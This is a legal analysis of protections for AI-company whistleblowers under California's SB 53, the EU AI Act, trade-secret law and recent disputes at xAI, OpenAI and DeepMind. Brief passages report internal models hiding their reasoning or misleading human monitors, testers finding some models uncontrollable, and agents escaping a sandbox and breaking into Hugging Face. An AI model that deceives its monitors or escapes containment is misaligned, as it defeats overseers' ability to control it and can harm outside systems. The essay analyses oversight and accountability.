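Three employers' groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to employee reports in a joint letter on SB 53. They called the danger test subjective and argued that existing law already protected people who raised concerns about AI safety. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which covers unsafe working conditions, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither would help the safety employee much, because her model endangers the public rather than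 her workplace, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers fraud on investors, although the groups described it as covering dangers to public health.

The groups' point that researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk is more serious, because even a good test produces false alarms when the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 released models exceed a biological threshold, and a reassessment flags 90% of those models but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so only about 32% of the flagged models are dangerous.

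If the company repeats the assessment with an equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, the second test will flag about 50 of those 140 models again, and 81% of those 50 will be dangerous. It will also wrongly clear four or five dangerous models. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably want to check a result before anyone reports it to the authorities.

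A 32% chance that a model on sale can help someone make a biological weapon is far too high to ignore. A company might use the same figure to argue that the employee had no reasonable cause to believe the model was dangerous. She could answer that SB 53 protects reports about risks, so such a chance may itself support a reasonable belief that the risk is material.

Debevoise, which advises employers, similarly argues that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the "broader context" of their company's priorities and competing considerations. For example, an evaluator who tests a model with its filters switched off might not know how well the filters work in the product. But Debevoise also advises companies to give whistleblowers that context where appropriate, and to make sure investigators have AI expertise. If the managers in the running case had repeated the test and shown the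 employee that the first result was wrong, they would have weakened any later claim that she reasonably believed it.

The authorities are also unlikely to receive many mistaken reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people might be in a position to report under the early draft, which covered more kinds of worker than the enacted law. It also suggested an advisory service, which SB 53 did not create, to help employees judge the scale of a risk before they reported it, with legal protection for those conversations. This would address the employers' worry, since an evaluator could discover a flaw in her test before she accused anyone.

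### What California can do with a report

If a safety employee calls the Attorney General's hotline, the Attorney General must refer the call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. It isn't obvious which authority that would be. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

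The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may also forward her report to other parts of the state or federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider risks to public safety, cybersecurity, national security and trade secrets. The Act doesn't require them to forward the report or to tell her what they did with it.

The public will learn very little, because her report is exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. There are so few frontier developers that even saying one report concerned a biological capability might help a company identify who made it, so the Attorney General may have to leave out details useful to legislators.

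Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million only if a large developer has broken the Act, no matter how dangerous the model is. The Act also doesn't expressly allow either state office to examine a model or order a company to withdraw it.

A report of danger alone could still have some effect. The Governor could press the company's executives, legislators could hold a hearing, and a federal agency with expertise in biological weapons could offer to repeat the assessment. A company that wants government contracts might find that offer hard to refuse. These responses depend on officials understanding the report. The Institute for Law & AI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative call for more technical expertise in the offices that receive these reports, and the Initiative would also let outside groups help assess them.

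### What the EU AI Office can do

The European AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office has been able to demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can seek for a single violation.

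In the running case, the AI Office could request the model's technical documentation and check whether it still contained the old result. It could then get access to the model and run its own assessment, so it wouldn't have to choose between the employee's word and her managers'. If the model exceeded the threshold and the safeguards were inadequate, the office could require better ones. A company that refused access or gave false information could be fined for that alone.

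These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, so the AI Office also needs a possible breach before it can use them. This requirement is much easier to meet than in California, because managers who ignore a serious danger have very likely breached Article 55.

It is too early to know how forcefully the office will act. Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. A dialogue might be enough if a company had overlooked a result, but managers who had deliberately hidden one could use the talks to delay.

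An employee in San Francisco may not be able to use these powers, because she is not certain to be protected if she contacts the AI Office herself. The Attorney General may not be able to forward her report either, because SB 53's list of permitted recipients does not include foreign authorities.

### Trade secrets and reports of danger alone

An employee who reports a capability may reveal something her employer regards as a trade secret, such as the design of a test. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the federal law that helps contractors, also protects some of her disclosures. Its immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), covers confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

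Courts have already applied the immunity. In *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, Grimes describes a court granting it to a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and disclosed some of them to her lawyer under a court order. In *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, Wallerstein and Stabile add that the immunity can defeat a claim under a state's trade secret law.

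The section does not cover a report of danger alone. Before 2016, the law exempted reports of a suspected violation to a government body with lawful authority over it. Congress removed the authority condition and added disclosures to lawyers, but still required a suspected violation. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* explains that Congress did not want trade secret law to deter informants from telling law enforcement about illegal activity. A court would therefore have little reason to extend the immunity to a lawful danger.

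The safety employee may be able to avoid this problem by naming a violation she suspects, such as a broken promise in the framework. The company could then argue that she didn't make the report "solely" to disclose that violation if half of it was about the danger. This argument seems weak when the danger is what makes the violation serious, and "solely" more naturally excludes motives such as helping a competitor. Still, she would be safer leaving out any secret unrelated to the suspected violation.

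If the company has already fired her for a report that alleged only danger, the firing is itself a suspected violation of section 1107.1, so she can give her lawyer the test results to investigate it. Section 1833(b) also lets her file trade secrets in court under seal, and this part of the immunity applies whatever her original report was about.

SB 53 indirectly fills much of the remaining gap. It grants no immunity from trade secret claims, but its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports also covers reports that allege only a danger. The company therefore shouldn't be able to sue an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement by reporting such a danger to the Attorney General.

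The company might instead sue her under trade secret law. She would argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, and that she had not misappropriated anything because the company could not lawfully require her to keep the information from the Attorney General. This should be a strong defence to a claim under California law. It is less certain to work against a federal claim, because a state can't abolish a right to sue that Congress created.

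Criminal prosecution is much less likely. The federal offence of stealing trade secrets requires intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and the employee has no such intent if she gives a test result to the Attorney General out of concern for the public.

If the engineer reports a suspected violation to the Attorney General in confidence, section 1833(b) protects her from a trade secret lawsuit, but the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 may still let her company fire her for handing over a document. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers, highlights this exception.

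A court would probably be reluctant to let a company defeat every report by calling its contents secret. Even so, a whistleblower would be wise to describe the violation in general terms and tell investigators which documents to ask for.

Employers must give notice of the federal immunity in any agreement with an employee or contractor about confidential information. A company that fails to do so can still sue, but it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from a person who never received the notice. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to files. It also doesn't expressly cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an employee who sent test results to officials in Brussels could not safely rely on it.

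### Hazardous and classified information

Leaked instructions for growing a pathogen could kill people, which is a far worse harm than a company suffers from a leaked trade secret. The California Legislature exempted employee reports from public records requests because it found that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety" if disclosed.

The three employers' groups doubted that the Office of Emergency Services could protect risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the Act could make people less safe. Their warning was about reports from companies, so it counts against a company duty to report as well as against employee reports. It may apply even more strongly to employee reports, because SB 53 requires the office to limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but has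 no matching rule for an employee's report about a model on sale.

The employers' groups also quoted Newsom's expert group, which had recommended an approach used in computer security. The experts wrote that developers can publish general information about a risk, but should disclose details of a specific vulnerability carefully and first warn the people who can fix it. The employers' groups presented this as a warning against the disclosures that SB 53 required. This overstates the experts' point, since they were discussing how to disclose safely, and SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk go to the state in confidence.

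The safety employee can do the same. She has already warned the people who can fix the model. When she contacts the Attorney General, she could write that the model corrected a failed laboratory procedure in 14 of 20 trials, while people using only the internet did so in 3 of 20. That would report the finding without helping an attacker. She should leave out the model's answers and any prompts that got past its refusals.

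Officials could not check her finding from those figures alone, and might not know whom to ask for help. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can run its own tests on the model, so an employee doesn't have to send the office anything dangerous.

Classified information needs separate treatment because SB 53 gives way to federal law and, where they strictly conflict, to a developer's contracts with federal agencies. An employee whose assessment used classified material should take the assessment only to officials authorized to receive it, not to the state hotline.

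### Why a company duty still needs employees

A legal duty would have made the managers' silence illegal without revealing it to anyone. Regulators who receive no report can't easily tell whether a company found nothing or hid what it found. Audits might uncover some hidden results, but auditors also depend on people inside the company to tell them which tests exist. The Institute for Law & AI itself describes SB 53's whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the Act's transparency requirements, so its criticism supports adding a company duty but not removing protection from employees.

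Suppose 80% of companies would obey a duty to report dangerous capabilities, and an employee would come forward at half of the companies that disobeyed. The authorities would learn of 80% of the findings from companies and 10% from employees, for a total of 90%. Without a duty, perhaps only 20% of companies would report voluntarily, and reports from employees at half of the rest would bring the total to 60%. These percentages are made up, and they probably understate the value of employee reports, because managers who expect an employee to expose them are more likely to obey.

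A company duty would also improve the employee's position. Once the company missed the deadline, she could report a violation without showing that the danger was specific and substantial. The engineer would have the same protection under section 1102.5, and the federal trade-secret immunity would cover a confidential report of the breach to the authorities. If legislators attached a penalty to the duty, the Attorney General could also sue the company for failing to report.

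The US Justice Department already encourages both staff and companies to report some corporate crimes. According to Debevoise, a pilot programme that began in 2024 offers awards to whistleblowers who provide new information about misconduct. Even if a whistleblower contacts the department first, a company that receives an internal complaint can earn a presumption that prosecutors won't charge it. To do so, it must report the misconduct itself as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. Debevoise warns that the awards may tempt employees to skip internal channels, because the department pays only for information it does not already have.

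California could adapt the deadline without the awards. If an employee reported internally that a released model exceeds a threshold, the company would have a fixed period to repeat the test, and would then have to either notify the state or record why the first result was wrong. That would give employers the chance they want to catch false alarms. But 120 days is a long time to keep selling a model that may help people make biological weapons, so the company should have to add temporary safeguards while it checks. The employee should also remain free to call the Attorney General during that period, in case her managers don't intend to repeat the test.

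## What has happened when AI company staff raised alarms

Courts have had very little chance to apply any of these protections to AI staff. The closest example to the running case is Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and its parent company, SpaceX. Kim sued in California on 9 June 2026, but xAI had dismissed him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A new statute doesn't normally apply to earlier conduct, and Kim makes no claim under section 1107.1, so his case tests the older law.

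### Kim's warnings at xAI

Kim's account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. No court appears to have ruled on its allegations.

According to the complaint, Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software for collecting training data. In December 2024 he was promoted to lead its research tools and began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. That month he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company devoted too few resources to safety. In January 2025 he told Hendrycks that Grok might give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He raised similar concerns with Ba, who indicated at least once that he wasn't worried about dangers such as Grok helping someone with anthrax. In July Kim proposed testing Grok more rigorously for biological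 risk and training it to refuse dangerous questions.

Kim and Hendrycks had also begun to study whether Grok treated racial groups differently. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. There he also helped collect data on catastrophic risks. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model. He presented his findings to the head of legal and later to Elon Musk.

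On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project, which Kim planned to present to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Hendrycks joined the meeting by phone and objected. That night, Hendrycks told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reasons.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The newspaper also reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had named Kim as its president a week before he sued. Hendrycks co-founded that organisation, so the companies' lawyers would probably question how independent Kim's main witness is. Messages that Ba and his colleagues sent in September 2025 would be better evidence for either side.

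### What Kim has to prove

Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5, so he needs reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a violation of law. It is hard to find a law that is broken when a chatbot gives advice on weapons. His lawyers cite 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), which makes it a federal crime to give someone information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that this person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. The complaint refers to users whose intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", but the statute requires actual knowledge, and a company rarely knows what one user among millions is planning.

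Kim could still win if he misread the law reasonably, as the forklift driver did in *Contreras*. In his favor, he is an engineer, and the statute exists and concerns weapons information. But the complaint says his understanding was that such outputs "could implicate" weapons laws, so a court might decide that he feared a future violation rather than believed one was happening.

If a court accepts that an engineer can reasonably think a chatbot's weapons advice breaks federal law, section 1102.5 could protect any California employee who reports that a model can give such advice, including those with no safety duties. The employee in the running example wouldn't have to show that the risk was catastrophic or that her company had broken a promise in its framework. She would also have better evidence than Kim, whose complaint describes no test that put Grok above a threshold for biological weapons.

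His reports of discrimination rest on better evidence, since he put his findings in writing and sent them to the company's lawyers, but their legal basis is also uncertain. The complaint relies on section 11549.63 of the Government Code, which states that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. That reads like a statement of principle, which is hard to violate. The passage fits his wrongful-discharge claim better, because that claim needs a public policy based on a statute. The passage also calls for guardrails against bioterrorism and cyberattacks, so if the court accepts it as a basis for his claim, an engineer fired for reporting only a danger could rely on it too.

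The lawyers also say Kim believed xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. This claim resembles the argument about false statements under SB 53, but it relies on general consumer law, which also covers developers too small to need a framework.

Another claim, under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, is largely similar but has the advantage of a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected conduct. Kim's proposals in July and his report in August both fall within that period. SB 53 put its whistleblower protections in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, so an employee who reports only a danger probably can't use this presumption.

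Kim also pleads unfair competition and claims that xAI breached its duty of good faith by firing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, and that duty doesn't change this. It can help someone whose employer fires him to avoid paying what he has already earned, but a claim over unvested shares is harder to make.

The timing supports Kim's case on the company's motive, as would proof that Ba kept changing his explanation. xAI might reply that "not working out" was an honest judgment about a project. It could also argue that it had no reason to punish Kim for asking for proper safety testing, since the complaint itself describes Musk as expecting it. But Kim only has to show that his reports contributed to the decision to dismiss him, and he says Ba made that decision.

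Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would have protected only part of what Kim did. He would almost certainly have been a covered employee from July 2025, when he was on the safety team and collecting data on catastrophic risks. In January 2025 he led research tools, so he would have been in the same position as the engineer when he gave his first warning about biological weapons. His reports of racial bias did not concern a catastrophic risk.

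In the allegation closest to concealment, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight says that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. The complaint doesn't claim that Kim reported this. If he had, he would probably have had no protection, like other Californian staff who report breaches of EU law.

*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary on the website of the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, overstates section 1102.5 by describing it as also covering reports of a threat to public health or safety. An employee who relied on that description and reported a danger without linking it to any law could lose her claim.

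### Arbitration, and the lack of rulings

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a formal answer from xAI or SpaceX, a ruling, or an attempt to move Kim's case to private arbitration. Such an attempt would not be surprising, since SpaceX tried it against eight engineers it had dismissed over a 2022 letter criticising Musk's sexual remarks. On 10 November the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that those engineers could stay in open court, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*.

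That ruling probably wouldn't help Kim, because the judges relied on a 2022 federal law that overrides arbitration agreements only in disputes about sexual harassment or assault. A day earlier, a California judge had reached the opposite result in an ordinary whistleblower case, sending a former executive's claim against the events company Live Nation to arbitration (Clough, 2026, *Live Nation Ex-VP Must Arbitrate $35M Whistleblower Suit*).

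The complaint doesn't mention whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement, but at least one xAI employee may have signed one. In a court filing against xAI, OpenAI (2025) alleged that a former xAI finance employee had left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity, and had filed an arbitration demand. OpenAI was xAI's opponent in that case, so it had an interest in making this allegation.

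No court appears to have applied section 1107.1 yet. This is weak evidence of how well the section works, because it has been in force for less than a year and claims can end in a private settlement or arbitration. If the law deters a company from punishing someone, there is also no court case. The Attorney General's first annual summary may at least show whether covered employees are reporting anything.

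### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In the best-known dispute between an AI company and its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the lifelong non-disparagement agreement required to keep his vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. The dispute never produced a retaliation ruling.

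No whistleblower statute fitted Kokotajlo's situation well, because he wanted to speak to the public rather than to managers or the authorities, and OpenAI was not punishing him for having reported a violation. The better legal argument was against OpenAI's agreement itself. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency, but no public enforcement action seems to have followed.

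In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangerous conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked them to tolerate criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

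SB 53 later gave covered employees some of this, including an anonymous reporting channel that reaches the directors. It did not add the independent organisation or protect employees who go public.

OpenAI changed its agreements because of publicity, which suggests that a frontier company can be sensitive to pressure from outside the courts. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the villains. Employees whom rival laboratories want to hire have the most leverage, but it depends on having a story that journalists can report. An employee whose evidence is a hazardous test result has less leverage because she can't responsibly publish the details.

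### Dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for its chatbot and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and attributed it to her sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and no court appears to have considered the dispute.

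If she sued for retaliation, section 1107.1 would be in force but probably wouldn't help, because the model conduct covered by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include exposing children to sexual content, even though that can do serious harm. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 and show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, such as one on child protection.

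OpenAI parted with three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not name the organisation or describe the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned a hidden capability.

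Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presented the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he is informed but not neutral. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more narrowly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

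On the facts made public, California law gives the researchers little protection. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists outside safety organisations as recipients of protected disclosures, however serious the danger. Grassley's federal bill wouldn't protect such a disclosure either. If the researchers had first raised the same danger with their managers, that earlier report could be protected separately. They would have to show that it contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would reply that it would have dismissed anyone who sent confidential files outside the company.

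In a similar earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had written to the board about weak security, and that the company later accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers for comments. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. The two cases suggest that a company is most likely to fight over confidentiality, and that a safety researcher who seeks a second opinion from outside takes a large legal risk.

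### Staff who spoke to the press

Many more people spoke anonymously in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes found the models impossible to control. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment.

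These claims differ from the running case because the models were not yet on sale and the companies didn't deny that there was a problem. But they describe something close to deception by a model, the only type of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm.

A safety employee who saw such behaviour would have a good claim to protection if she told the Attorney General, but probably not if she told a reporter. The sources are protected mainly because their employers don't know who they are, and a company that identified one could probably dismiss her for breaching confidentiality.

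Staff at Google DeepMind in London feel similarly constrained. Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Washington Post* report, describes a broad non-disparagement clause that many of them signed as a condition of their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. Some doubted that Google could enforce it, but one employee said it was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

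British law protects staff more than the clause suggests. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, or that somebody is deliberately concealing information about the danger. She doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. The Act also voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. In the running case, an employee in London could report both the danger and the managers' silence. Her main problem would be the word "likely", which an appeal tribunal has read as "more probable than not" in a related part of the Act. The Act also sets much stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling her employer.

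### Warning about the Hugging Face break-in beforehand

Sayidali and colleagues imagined an OpenAI evaluator who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in. In their scenario, she realises in early July 2026 that the agents might escape from the sandbox. She asks her managers to postpone the test, and they dismiss her.

Whether SB 53 protects her could depend on which danger she describes. If she predicts exactly what happened, the harm is too small to qualify under section 1107.1(a)(1), even though the agents acted without meaningful human oversight.

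She has a better claim if she writes instead that the same agents, with their safety filters off, could disable a hospital network, even though they never did. Courts should judge her belief on what she knew when she wrote the warning. She would need evidence that the agents could do that much damage, such as an earlier run in which they attacked comparable systems. Her warning would be unusually specific for an AI risk, since she could name the models, the sandbox and the date of the test. Her claim would again be weakest on how likely such severe harm was.

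Section 1102.5 is also hard to apply to her warning. Breaking into computers is a crime, but generally only when a person acts knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The break-in had also not happened yet when she gave her warning. She would have a stronger case if the company's framework promised particular security measures for tests like this one and her managers had skipped them, because she could then report an existing violation of SB 53. An employee who discovered the break-in afterwards, and found that the company was hiding it, could more easily believe that she was reporting a crime.

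Under Grassley's bill, managers who ignored a well-founded warning would arguably have failed to respond appropriately. But she would still need to point to a danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it is doubtful that a raid on one company's dataset would count.

### What companies' own policies promise

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

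The published promises differ in which concerns they allow people to raise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, any employee can raise potential violations of the framework or concerns about how the company implements it. The engineer in the running case could therefore use it to report a model above a threshold that managers had ignored, but it is less suited to a danger for which the framework has no threshold.

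In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report non-compliance with the policy. That channel doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of the policy. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This second promise applies even when there has been no breach, but it doesn't give staff permission to disclose the company's confidential test results.

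Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against any worker who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law, but it does not mention reports of danger that involve no violation. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 says employees have whistleblower protections when they raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. These protections do not depend on a violation, but a capability that might help an attacker in two years is hard to call imminent. Kim, whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, had raised his concerns inside the company.

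A company policy is also harder to enforce than a statute. A dismissed employee may be able to argue that the promise formed part of her contract, but the company wrote it and can usually change it for the future. The policy is more useful as evidence, because a company that has invited staff to report results above a threshold will struggle to justify dismissing someone for doing so.

### How often tips work, and how often people suffer for them

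Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of whether staff at frontier AI companies know their rights. The people who gave accounts from OpenAI and DeepMind chose to speak, so they may be better informed or more dissatisfied than their colleagues. Research on other industries is much better but mostly concerns fraud.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. None of the laws on AI danger offers such a reward.

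A 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that employees played a similar role in 1,921 cases of fraud against employers, as described by investigators. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and 52% of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed about 22% of all cases, close to the figure for large companies.

Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered, so neither shows what share of all wrongdoing employees reveal. It is also unclear whether employees matter more or less for exposing dangerous AI capabilities than for exposing fraud. They may matter more because fraud has victims who notice missing money, while a capability that has hurt nobody has no victims to notice it. But outside researchers can test a model that is on sale and may find the capability themselves, which they can't do with a company's accounts.

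Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation vary widely with the people studied. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined employees who exposed major frauds at large companies, where the employer had most to lose. Of those whose names became known, 82% had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees in 2010 about wrongdoing of every size. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified as the source said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

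The safety employee's situation is closer to that of the first group, since her report could cost her company a major product. The federal figure has its own bias, because respondents judged for themselves whether a poor review or an unwelcome transfer was a reprisal. Neither figure measures how many people said nothing.

Internal reports may also benefit the company that receives them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff used these systems more faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements over the following years. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, but the finding is evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of trouble.
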